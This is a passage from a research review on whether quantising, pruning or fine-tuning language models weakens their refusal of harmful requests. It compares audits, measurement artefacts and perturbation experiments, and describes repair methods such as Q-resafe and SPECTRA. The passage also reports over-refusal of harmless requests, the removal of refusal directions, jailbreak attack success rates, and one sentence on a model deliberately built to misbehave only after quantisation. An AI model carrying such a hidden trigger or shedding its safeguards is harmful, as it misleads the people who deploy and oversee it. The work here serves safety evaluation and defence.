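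*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found no method that was safest for every model. The study put 1,067 difficult questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and used Gemma 2 27B to judge the replies. At full precision, 93.1% of Llama's replies were safe. At 4 bits, the share was 93.3% with the QUIK method, 89.5% with AWQ and 84.4% with QUIP#. Mistral's share fell from 84.8% at full precision to 83.1% with AWQ and 76.4% with QUIK, which was the best 4-bit method for Llama but the worst for Mistral.

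These changes are small compared with the effect of deliberately removing refusal. In the same study, removing Llama's refusal directions lowered its share of safe replies by 29.8 percentage points, to 63.3%. Rounding to 4 bits lowered that share by at most 8.6 points.

At 2 bits, safety depended heavily on the quantisation method. With AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a learned table, 89.0% of Llama's replies were safe, more than with QUIP# at 4 bits. Human reviewers of the 2-bit QUIP# build found that unsafe replies had risen from 7.4% to 13.5% and gibberish or repeated text from 0.7% to 6.3%, so some of the lost safety at 2 bits came from a more general breakdown in the model's output.

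Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five quantisation methods. In English, Gemma-7B gave safe replies to 92.9% of harmful requests at full precision and 93.7% after AWQ. Most other changes in English were also small. Apart from one failed build, the largest was a fall of 4.6 percentage points in Llama under GPTQ.

The results were worse in Korean and Arabic than in English. Refusal in those languages was already weak in two of the three models, and quantisation weakened it further. AWQ lowered Gemma's share of safe replies in Korean from 50.9% to 45.3%. In Arabic, Llama's share fell from 31.9% to 24.7% under AWQ and to 15.3% under GPTQ. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantisation generally compromises safety, but the Korean and Arabic results support this much better than the English ones do. Nearly all the other audits tested only English, so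 they may have missed the larger effects.

Part of the fall in the share of safe replies may not be due to harmful compliance. Al Hakim and colleagues' judge could also label a reply as invalid, meaning irrelevant or nonsensical, and a rise in invalid replies lowers the safe share. Gemma-7B produced nonsense when the researchers quantised it with SmoothQuant, which also rounds the activations. Its measured attack success rate on two other tests was still 100%, which shows how much nonsensical replies can distort the results.

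Quantisation can greatly reduce a model's ability without greatly reducing its refusal. When Llama was quantised with GPTQ, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the attack success rate on a test of harmful requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. This pattern is the reverse of Kadadekar's hidden dangers.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports a smaller test that includes more recent models. IBM's Granite 4.1 3B refused 90% of harmful prompts at full precision and 100% at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all of them at both. Gemma 4 E2B refused 90% at full precision. Phi-3.5-mini refused only 20 to 30% at either precision. The paper attributes this weakness partly to quantisation, but the model already refused few prompts at full precision, so quantisation could not have reduced the number by much.

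### How a detector can invent an effect

A study can report a fall in refusal when only the wording of the refusals has changed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, set out when this happens. If π is the true refusal rate, the measured rate m is:

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Here s is the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and c is the share of other replies that it correctly classifies as non-refusals. A detector that is better than chance can show a change in the refusal rate that didn't happen only if quantisation changes s or c. If both stay the same, the detector may still understate a real change.

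Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after quantisation, and the detector never flags any other reply as a refusal. Before quantisation, the detector detects 95% of refusals, so the measured refusal rate is 85.5%. Quantisation then makes the wording of refusals more varied, and the detector detects only 60% of them. The measured rate falls to 54%, although the model refuses as often as before. Kadadekar's dangerous builds did use more varied wording, so this could explain some of their fall in direct refusal, but the judge's labels suggest that it can't explain most of the fall.

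Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their first refusal detector looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. It missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long preamble. Of the remaining refusals that human annotators had identified, it found only 60%. A corrected version accounted for curly apostrophes and long preambles.

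With the corrected detector, refusal fell significantly in four of the eight models at 4 bits (NF4) and rose significantly in none. It fell by 4.0 points in SmolLM2-135M, 9.8 in SmolLM2-360M, 6.2 in Gemma 3 1B and 18.5 in SmolLM2-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 1B, refusal fell by 0.4 points, compared with more than 60 in Kadadekar's audit.

Refusal fell by an average of 4.7 points across the eight models. After using the human labels to adjust for detector errors, Abbas and colleagues estimated that refusal fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. Replies that neither refused nor helped made up the remaining 1 point. The direction of the change looks fairly secure, since it also appeared in the labels of two guard models. Its size is less certain because the estimate assumes that detector errors were the same at both precisions, and the human sample was too small to test this well.

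The same study also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, which a developer would miss by testing only harmful requests. Quantising to 4 bits barely changed the average across all the models, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but over-refusal rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Results at 8 bits can also depend on which prompts a program processes together in a batch. With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, shuffling the prompts changed whether 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 replies counted as refusals, compared with one reply at 16 bits. NF4 leaves the activations at 16 bits, and in Abbas and colleagues' separate multiple-choice tests, answers under NF4 hardly depended on the batch.

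### Refusals lost and gained

A model's overall refusal rate can stay the same even when its responses to individual prompts change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, counted these changes in six models, using 100 harmful prompts. They tested 8-bit and 4-bit builds, as well as pruned versions with the smallest 10% or 20% of weights set to zero. They report how often a model switched between refusing and complying in either direction, and how often it stopped refusing. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives how often a model began refusing prompts it had previously answered, and the net change can be calculated from there.

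| Model | Outcomes that flipped at 4 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits | Net change in refusals at 4 bits | Net change after 20% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21 | 5 | +11 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 4 | −3 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 22 | 10 | +2 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 | +2 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 9 | 0 | −2 |

Across all 24 combinations of model and compression that Li and colleagues tested, the net change ranged from a loss of 5 refusals to a gain of 11, which doesn't support their conclusion that compression systematically degrades safety. The lost refusals still matter, because each is a harmful request that the original model would have declined. Llama 3.2 1B lost 14 refusals when pruned and 5 when quantised, before counting any it gained. But almost any altered model will lose some refusals, so counting losses alone doesn't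 show that a model refuses less overall.

Even an unaltered model can refuse a prompt on one run and not on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran four models repeatedly on 876 harmful prompts, varying only the temperature and the random seed, and found that 18 to 28% of prompts got a refusal on some runs but not on others. Li and colleagues removed this randomness by always choosing the most likely token. Even then, a very small change to the weights can change the outcome when the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) therefore compares quantisation with other disturbances matched to it.

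Abbas and colleagues also cite work by Wu and others that uses how much quantisation shrinks a model's margin, meaning its lead for the preferred answer, to predict how many answers will change. For example, a shift of 0.5 towards complying would reverse a decision where refusing led by 0.3, but not one where it led by 2.0.

A hundred prompts are also too few to measure small net changes. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for planning such comparisons. At the usual statistical settings, the smallest net change that a test can reliably detect is no more than:

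2.8 × √(share of outcomes that flip / number of prompts)

For Llama 3.2 1B in Li and colleagues' study, the smallest change that a test of this size can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(0.21 / 100), or about 13 percentage points. It could easily miss a change of 3 or 4 points. The falls of more than 50 points in Kadadekar's audit are much too large to be due to chance.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Models | Formats near 4 bits | Method of scoring | Result near 4 bits |
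|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, 1.2 to 7.6 billion | Q4_K_M, AWQ, GPTQ | Phrase matching and judges | Under 3 points for Q4_K_M by judge; falls of up to 68 for AWQ and GPTQ by direct refusal |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, 0.135 to 1.7 billion | NF4 | Phrase matching, guard models and people | Average fall of 3.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Six, 1 to 8 billion | NF4 | Phrase matching | Net change of −3 to +11 points |
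| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | AWQ | Six judges | Attack success unchanged or lower in seven |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Two, 7 and 8 billion | AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# | A judge, checked by people | Safe replies down by up to 8.6 points |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three, 7 to 8 billion | AWQ, GPTQ | Classifiers and a judge | Under 5 points in English; falls of up to 16.5 in Arabic |

Bit width explains little here, because all these results are for about 4 bits. It matters more at lower precision. Refusal in Kadadekar's Q2_K builds changed by up to 16 points, according to the judge's labels. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), by Park and others, reports that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

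Size probably matters somewhat at 4 bits too. Refusal fell most in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models mostly changed by less than 10 points in English. But Abbas and colleagues found almost no change in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and a large fall in SmolLM2-1.7B. How reliably a model refused before quantisation may be a better predictor. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench requests at full precision and lost less than a point, while Prasad and Pal's worst result came from the model with the weakest starting safety.

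The choice of prompts and detector can make a large difference on its own. Two of the audits tested Llama 3.2 1B in the same 4-bit format, NF4, but Abbas and colleagues found that 0.8% of outcomes flipped, while Li and colleagues found 21%. Li and colleagues' detector counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so it would also count an answer that complied but added a warning. Their prompts may also have included more borderline requests than AdvBench, where most requests are plainly harmful.

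The method of quantisation could explain why Llama 3.2 1B kept its refusals under NF4 and Q4_K_M but lost them under AWQ and GPTQ. AWQ and GPTQ both rely on sample text, and if that text contains few refusals, the methods may do little to preserve them. However, Prasad and Pal found AWQ harmless in most models, and Al Hakim and colleagues found that it changed little in English. A fault in Kadadekar's builds, or in the way the software prompted them, therefore seems at least as likely as a general weakness of the two methods. Running the 16-bit model and the quantised builds in the same software, with identical prompts, would help show which explanation is right.

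Until someone does that, the falls of more than 50 points should not be treated as typical of 4-bit quantisation. A loss of a few points is more typical in English. But separate groups, without relying on Kadadekar's data, found much larger changes in SmolLM2-1.7B under NF4 and SmolLM3-3B under AWQ. A maker who releases several builds of a small model has good reason to test refusal in each build, in every language the model supports.

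Even testing each build may not cover how people run it, because some programs also quantise the key-value cache, the working memory that holds a model's calculations about earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this in 11 models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found that Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed. The user's software controls this setting, so two people running the same file could get different refusal rates.

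These changes are accidental, but *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a publisher can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantises it.

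## Whether the rounding itself causes the change

Rounding a model to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly. The audits that disagree about refusal at 4 bits all compare quantised builds with their originals, so they can't show whether a shift in refusal comes from the particular errors that rounding made or whether any errors of that size would have had the same effect.

The answer affects how much a maker can learn from one test. If errors the size of the rounding error always push a given model the same way, the maker could measure the shift once and expect it in every 4-bit build. If the shift depends on the pattern of the errors, two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently. The main evidence comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), in which Kaya replaced the rounding error with artificial errors of the same size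 and retested the models.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The main 4-bit builds used the default method of MLX, a program for running models on Apple computers. Each model also had an 8-bit build, which predicts text almost exactly as well as the original. This build served as a baseline for noise, because a change that also appears at 8 bits is little evidence of an effect specific to 4 bits.

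In the jailbreak test, the models received 400 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and wrote their whole replies themselves. In the forced-start test, they received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. A judge model then labelled the rest of the reply as harmful or not. Refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens, so a weakened refusal should be easiest to detect there. The table shows the change from the original to the 4-bit build, in percentage points.

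| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak requests fulfilled | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Harmful continuations, forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. Llama fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak requests at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, or 41 fewer out of 400. At 8 bits the fall was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. When Kaya forced Llama's replies to the same requests to begin with a generic agreeable opening, the 4-bit fall also shrank to 1.3 points. Rounding seems to have made Llama more likely to open with a refusal, without much effect on what it does once it has started to comply.

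Qwen2.5 3B became less safe only in the forced-start test, where harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the judge. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build wrote each reply. Weighting these labels to represent all 562 requests gave an estimated rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

Much of the gap between 6.2 and 19.4 comes from replies that Kaya cut off at 128 tokens. Of the 4-bit Qwen build's replies, 85% reached that limit, and many opened with something like a refusal, then began to comply just before the cutoff. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver what the request asked for, while the judge tended to count only replies that contained the harmful content itself. The direction of the shift is therefore much better established than its size.

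Kaya kept 400 jailbreak prompts in reserve to check the results of a trial run on 200 others. In the trial, the 4-bit build of Qwen3 4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the reserved prompts the rise was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests, though a small real shift remains possible.

### Why one changed reply proves nothing

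Li and colleagues' counts showed that compressed models gain and lose individual refusals even when the overall rate barely moves. Kaya's 8-bit builds show that even a very small disturbance can cause these changes. Kaya ran the same Qwen2.5 and Llama weights twice and got identical text, so the software added no randomness. At 8 bits, only 8% of Qwen2.5 3B's forced-start replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3 4B's still matched the original token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests respectively, while the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. Many replies were evidently close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

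Llama at 4 bits is the clearest example. In the forced-start test, its label changed on 104 of the 562 requests, with 52 becoming harmful and 52 becoming harmless. Reporting only the 52 that became harmful could make the build look dangerous, although the net change was zero. On the jailbreak prompts, 67 labels changed, and 54 of those went from fulfilling the request to not fulfilling it. Only the jailbreak result is evidence of an overall effect. If rounding had no such effect, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times.

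Other researchers have found the same instability outside refusal. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so their accuracy stayed about the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score, and the switching depended strongly on how uncertain the model was.

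*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that restarting vLLM, a program for serving models, changed up to 22 of roughly 2,400 decisions, even though the weights stayed the same. In that study, the share of decisions that changed in the 4-bit builds was at least 4.96 percentage points higher than the share changed by any source of noise other than quantisation.

### Llama's build was not safer

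Kaya tested whether the fall from 45.0% to 34.8% in fulfilled jailbreak requests was an improvement by giving the models harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The original Llama refused 9.5% of these, wholly or partly, and the 4-bit build refused 15.2%. The refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

The 4-bit build therefore seems to react more strongly to the style of a jailbreak without being better at recognising harm. Llama's log odds of complying, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by 0.43 on the harmful requests and by 0.54 on the harmless ones. If the model had become better at telling them apart, the fall would be much larger on the harmful requests. But the rise in refusals of harmless requests amounts to 12 prompts out of 210, and Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the jailbreak result.

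The two Qwen models refused fewer harmless requests after rounding. Qwen2.5 3B's refusal rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on plain harmless requests, though this was not significant after correction, and Qwen3 4B's fell by 8.6 points on harmless requests styled as jailbreaks.

### Errors of the same size that are not rounding

The 4-bit build can be written as W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.234 rounded to 0.2, so its entry in E is −0.034. Kaya built full-precision models of the form W + aE, where the number a scales the error.

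Setting a = −1 reverses every error, so the example weight moves up to 0.268 instead of down to 0.2 as in the 4-bit build. The weight moves to 0.217 with a = ½ and to 0.166 with a = 2. As a check, Kaya also built a full-precision model with a = 1. It reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B and −10.7 for Llama, so the software that handles compressed weights did not cause them.

Kaya gave other models errors as large as E but in a different pattern. For three models, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each group kept the same errors in different places. For three more, Kaya replaced E with random numbers, scaled so that each row of a weight matrix changed by the same total amount as it had under E.

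If the shuffled errors, the random errors and the mirror image all moved a model in the same direction as real rounding, the shift would reflect how that model responds to any disturbance of that size. If the shifts from the shuffled and random errors averaged about zero, or if the mirror image reversed the shift, the pattern of the errors would matter. If E causes the shift, halving E should make the shift smaller and doubling E should make it larger.

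| Change to the original weights | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size (a = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

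The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 3B and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. The mirror images moved in the opposite direction from the real builds, although neither result was significant on its own. The shifts also grew almost in proportion to the size of the error. Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

A simple approximation would produce all of these results. Suppose each weight has a sensitivity g, which is how much a small increase in that weight changes the lead that refusing has over complying. Then, for errors e:

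change in lead ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Shuffling the errors breaks the match between each error and its sensitivity, so the sum can be positive or negative. It is not necessarily small, though. One shuffled Llama model moved by −7.3 points, and one with random errors moved by +6.5.

Llama's six artificial versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals allow for chance in the choice of prompts, but not in the draw of random errors. Real rounding might therefore be no more harmful or protective than other errors of that size, and Llama's 4-bit build might just have had an unusually large one-sided effect. The experiment provides good evidence that this build's errors caused its shift, but no reason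 to expect that rounding in general makes models refuse less or more.

Half of Llama's rounding error reduced fulfilled jailbreak requests by 5.8 points but raised the average loss per token on harmless replies by only 0.005, compared with 0.038 for the full error. Developers often judge a build by how well it predicts text, and that check would probably miss a rise of 0.005. Conversely, MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5 3B's loss more than any other working MLX format that Kaya tested, but left its rate of harmful continuations almost unchanged.

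### Other builds and another behaviour

If the pattern of the errors matters, different quantisation methods should shift the same model differently, and Kaya found that they did. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5 3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Its larger file doesn't explain that, because an MLX build of Qwen2.5 3B with the same 5.0 bits per weight did shift.

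Kadadekar reported the largest losses in the conflicting audits, with refusal in Llama 3.2 3B falling by more than 20 points under both AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. Kaya's test used different prompts and software, so it isn't a direct replication, but its results add to the suspicion that something particular to Kadadekar's builds or software caused the losses.

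Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, used similar controls on a harmless behaviour. They gave Qwen2.5 7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been prompted to prefer pandas. At 16 bits, the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, against 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. One 4-bit method raised this to 61–67% and another, NF4, lowered it to 28–30%, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. Shuffling one set of errors changed the preference to between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original strength, measured as the gap from the neutral models.

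This is good independent evidence that the pattern of errors matters, but the size of the effect may not carry over to refusal. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly praised pandas, the preference varied about five times less between quantisation methods than it did in the number-trained models. Refusal training also teaches its behaviour openly, so refusal might be closer to this more stable case. However, the number-trained models' weights had also changed more, and the study can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the kind of training.

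### Narrow leads and a direction that survives

One possible explanation is that rounding breaks refusals when the margin between refusing and complying at the first token is small. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) measured these margins and compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors. The refusals that broke had the smallest margins at full precision, but the noise model predicted fewer broken refusals than actually occurred.

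*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives the underlying formula, for models that score which of two replies is better. If quantisation adds random noise with a typical size of σ to a margin m, then:

probability of a reversed decision = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the formula predicts that a decision with a margin of 0.3 will reverse 38% of the time and one with a margin of 2.0 will reverse 2% of the time. Across 30 combinations of scoring model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of reversed decisions had margins smaller than 2σ. The formula badly underestimated reversals for Qwen2.5 3B acting as a judge under one 4-bit method, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would reverse when 37.6% did.

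Margins explain fairly well which replies are likely to change, but not why Llama's changes went mostly in one direction. Llama originally fulfilled 45% of the jailbreak requests, so noise that pushed equally in both directions should have produced roughly as many new fulfilments as new refusals, unless the fulfilled requests had much narrower margins. Something must have shifted the margins on average, as the sum of errors and sensitivities would.

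The refusal direction survives quantisation almost intact, so it seems an unlikely place to find that shift. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the direction in compressed copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after 8-bit quantisation or AWQ, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning. They argue that this difference explains why quantised models stay safer than pruned ones.

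Their own results don't fit that explanation very well. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had similarities of 0.35 and 0.34, but one fulfilled 17% of plainly worded harmful requests and the other 60%. In Llama 3, the pruned version whose direction had changed less was the less safe of the two.

A model's activations can also move along the refusal direction while the direction itself stays the same. Kaya measured this with projections and found that the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 3B moved away from refusal, as predicted, while its mirror image moved slightly towards it. But MXFP4, another 4-bit format, and one of the random errors moved the model nearly as far without making it more compliant. In Llama, the double-size error caused the largest rise in refusal, yet it moved the activations away from refusal. The projection is related to the behaviour but doesn't predict which builds will shift.

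Later steps between this internal signal and the chosen token may matter more. When Masud and Shefa quantised only the output layer, to 3 bits, the panda preference fell from 53–56% to 41–42%, although their training had never changed that layer. The activations leading up to it were unchanged, so the loss must have come from turning them into words. Nobody has shown yet that refusal weakens in this way. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, explains lost refusals by whether refusal uses the same activation channels as unusually large values, but it studies quantisation of the key-value cache, which leaves the weights unchanged.

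### Testing the build that people will run

Kaya tested three models from two companies and ran the full set of artificial errors only in the two cases where a shift appeared. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only forced-start replies. In two of the three models, the judge agreed with those labels less than Kaya had required in advance. Replies were short, though both shifts persisted when Kaya tripled the length limit for 150 prompts. The models always chose the most likely token, while many apps add some randomness. With randomness added, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start requests, almost as often as the original and the 4-bit build did (19.4%).

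Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.2 GB at 8 bits, compared with 1.7 GB at 4 bits, which is a lot for a phone. At 4 bits, neither the number of bits, the loss on ordinary text nor the refusal direction reliably identified the builds that shifted, so developers have to test each build against its original, as Masud and Shefa also advise.

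Testing for this means giving the original and quantised versions the same prompts and counting the labels that change in each direction, with an 8-bit build alongside to show how many change anyway. The prompts should include harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, because without them a build like Llama's will look like an improvement. If about 17% of labels change, as they did for Llama, the formula from Zhuang and colleagues suggests that 400 prompts can reliably detect a net shift of about 6 percentage points. Smaller shifts need more prompts. The result applies only to the build tested, even if another file has the same model name and bit width.

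## Methods meant to make safety last after release

A developer can try to repair a build that refuses less than the original, and a maker can try to prevent that loss before release. Researchers often describe both as making safety robust, a term that covers three aims. Some methods help refusal survive quantisation and customisation by people who don't intend to weaken it. Others try to stop people from deliberately removing it. A third method, data filtering, leaves dangerous material out of pretraining so that a model without refusals has less dangerous knowledge to output.

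So far, the repairs work fairly well after changes that weren't meant to remove safety, but training meant to resist deliberate removal has mostly failed in outside tests. Filtering the training data has withstood the most retraining, but it covers only the subjects the maker filtered out, and a user can often supply the missing information in the prompt.

### Repairing a quantised model

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model to repair the quantised one. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method always treats the original's reply as the better one, so nobody has to label the replies by hand. Direct preference optimisation then trains the quantised model towards the original's replies.

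Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to limit side effects. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes with the weight. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.1, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Q-resafe rescores the weights during training and rounds its changes so that the repaired model stays in its compressed format.

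The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled. The original model fulfilled 0.3%. LLM-QAT is a form of quantisation-aware training, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantised model.

| Bits per weight | QLoRA | AQLM | LLM-QAT | AWQ | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.7% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 42.3% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 1.8% |
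| 3 | 67.3% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 29.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 12.4% |

At 4 and 8 bits, the repair restored nearly all of the lost refusals without lowering the model's score on a test of conversation quality. At 2 bits, about one harmful request in eight still succeeded.

Rounding probably caused only part of the damage that Q-resafe repaired. QLoRA did almost as much harm at 8 bits as at 4, although rounding to 8 bits changes a model far less. In these tests, QLoRA, AQLM and LLM-QAT all fine-tuned the model on harmless conversations, which could account for much of the lost safety. If so, Q-resafe may help developers who customise a model as well as those who compress it.

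Choosing which weights to update mainly saved time. When Chen and colleagues updated every weight, attack success fell to 1.6%. Updating the top 60% brought it to 1.8% and cut training time from 2.1 to 1.2 GPU-hours. Updating only the top 20% left it at 13.9%. Wei and colleagues had disabled refusal in the same model by removing less than 3% of its weights, so repairing refusal seems to involve many more weights than breaking it. Ordinary direct preference optimisation repaired the QLoRA model as well as Q-resafe did, but took about three times as long.

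Because AWQ involves no fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues tried a simpler repair for it, keeping the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. Across six ways of sampling replies, the original Llama model fulfilled 18 to 30% of harmful requests, the AWQ build 30 to 42%, and the repaired build 18 to 31%. The repair worked, but it makes the model larger. If 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits, the share Q-resafe selects by default, the average would be 11.2 bits per weight. A 3-billion-parameter model would then take up 4.2 GB instead of 1.7 GB, which defeats the purpose of quantising it for a phone.

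Q-resafe also helped when harmful examples got into the data used for quantisation. Attack success in Llama rose by 13.6 percentage points with the repair, compared with up to 92.3 points without it. That is still a serious loss of refusal, so a developer would do better to check the data first.

### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

RefusalGuard protects refusal during fine-tuning, so it cannot help a developer who has already fine-tuned a model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* presents SPECTRA, which repairs a fine-tuned model by editing its weights directly.

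SPECTRA takes the refusal direction r from the original model. It then runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and finds the patterns that they most strongly produce in one layer's output. If h is the layer's output for some request and Πh is the part of h made up of those patterns, the edit changes the output to:

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

The number α sets the strength of the edit. For example, if r has length 1, α is 0.5 and Πh extends 4 units along r, the edit adds another 2 units in the direction of refusal. A harmless request should produce little of these patterns, so the edit should add almost nothing. Because the change is in the weights, the model runs as fast as before.

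The edit amplifies a refusal signal that is still present. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical text, the layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original. Almost none of that loss came from changes to the layer's own weights; earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal. The signal's survival fits the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests after they stop refusing them. The formula implies that if retraining had reversed the signal, making r · Πh negative, the edit would push the model further from refusing.

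The researchers tested SPECTRA on five publicly available fine-tuned models made from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. The automated jailbreak, GCG, uses access to the model's weights. The specialist requests are harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests | Automated jailbreak | Specialist harmful requests |
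|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0%, 0% | 31%, 6% | 28.8%, 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0%, 0% | 66%, 43% | 17.0%, 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0%, 0% | 62%, 47% | 8.5%, 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1%, 0% | 36%, 0% | 20.0%, 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21%, 0% | 66%, 1% | 71.8%, 7.0% |

SPECTRA worked extremely well on the Gemma finance model, the only one of the five that had become much less likely to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. It helped the Llama finance model much less. The main results don't include the original models, so we can't tell from them how much of the weakness to jailbreaks came from fine-tuning, and some of what SPECTRA fixed may have been there before.

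On 1,000 everyday, harmless instructions, the refusal rate rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any model. That is a good result, but the test would mostly have missed refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Gemma finance model also lost 5 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. Each model needed its own settings, so a developer would have to repeat some of this testing for every repair.

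### Training for a flatter loss

A model can refuse reliably at its exact weights and much less reliably at weights very close to them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure this with a gap between two losses:

gap = average loss after small random changes to the weights − loss at the exact weights

If one model's safety loss is 0.10 at its exact weights and averages 0.30 at nearby weights, the gap is 0.20. A second model with a loss of 0.12 at its exact weights and an average of 0.16 nearby is slightly worse before quantisation but probably safer afterwards. Researchers call the second model's loss flatter because it rises less around the exact weights.

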